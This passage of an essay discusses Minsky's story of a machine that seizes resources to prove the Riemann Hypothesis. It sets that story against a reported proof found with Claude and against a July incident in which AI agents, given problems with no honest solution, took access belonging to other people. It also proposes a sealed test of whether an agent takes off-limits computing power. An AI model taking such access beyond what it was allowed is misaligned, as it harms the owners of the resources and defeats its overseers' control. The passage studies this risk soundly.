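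On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). He had found it with the company's AI, Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge guided the approach, but Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

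An AI system has now done what the machine in Minsky's story was meant to do, without the disaster, but this neither refutes nor confirms the scenario. The story is about a machine that cares only about the proof, has no limit on what it will use and is powerful enough to take what it wants. Claude worked with a person who directed it, and its developers had trained it for many purposes besides mathematics. Its success therefore doesn't test the claim about what an unbounded maximiser would do. It shows that AI can solve the problem, which Minsky assumed in his story.

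The proof does provide a counterexample to a stronger claim that people sometimes draw from such stories, that any machine able to solve a problem this hard would have to be a single-minded maximiser. It also shows that solving the problem required far less than a planet's worth of computing power, which nobody could have known when Minsky told the story.

The July incident is a closer match. The agents there also had a technical problem that sounded harmless, and many of them had one with no honest solution. They kept looking for ways to succeed and took access that belonged to other people. A direct test of Minsky's idea would combine the two cases. In a sealed environment, researchers could give an agent an unsolved mathematical problem and too little computing power, put more computing power within reach but off limits, and see whether the agent takes it. They could then repeat the test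 with a problem from biology, and with a version of the model that had never been rewarded for breaking a rule.
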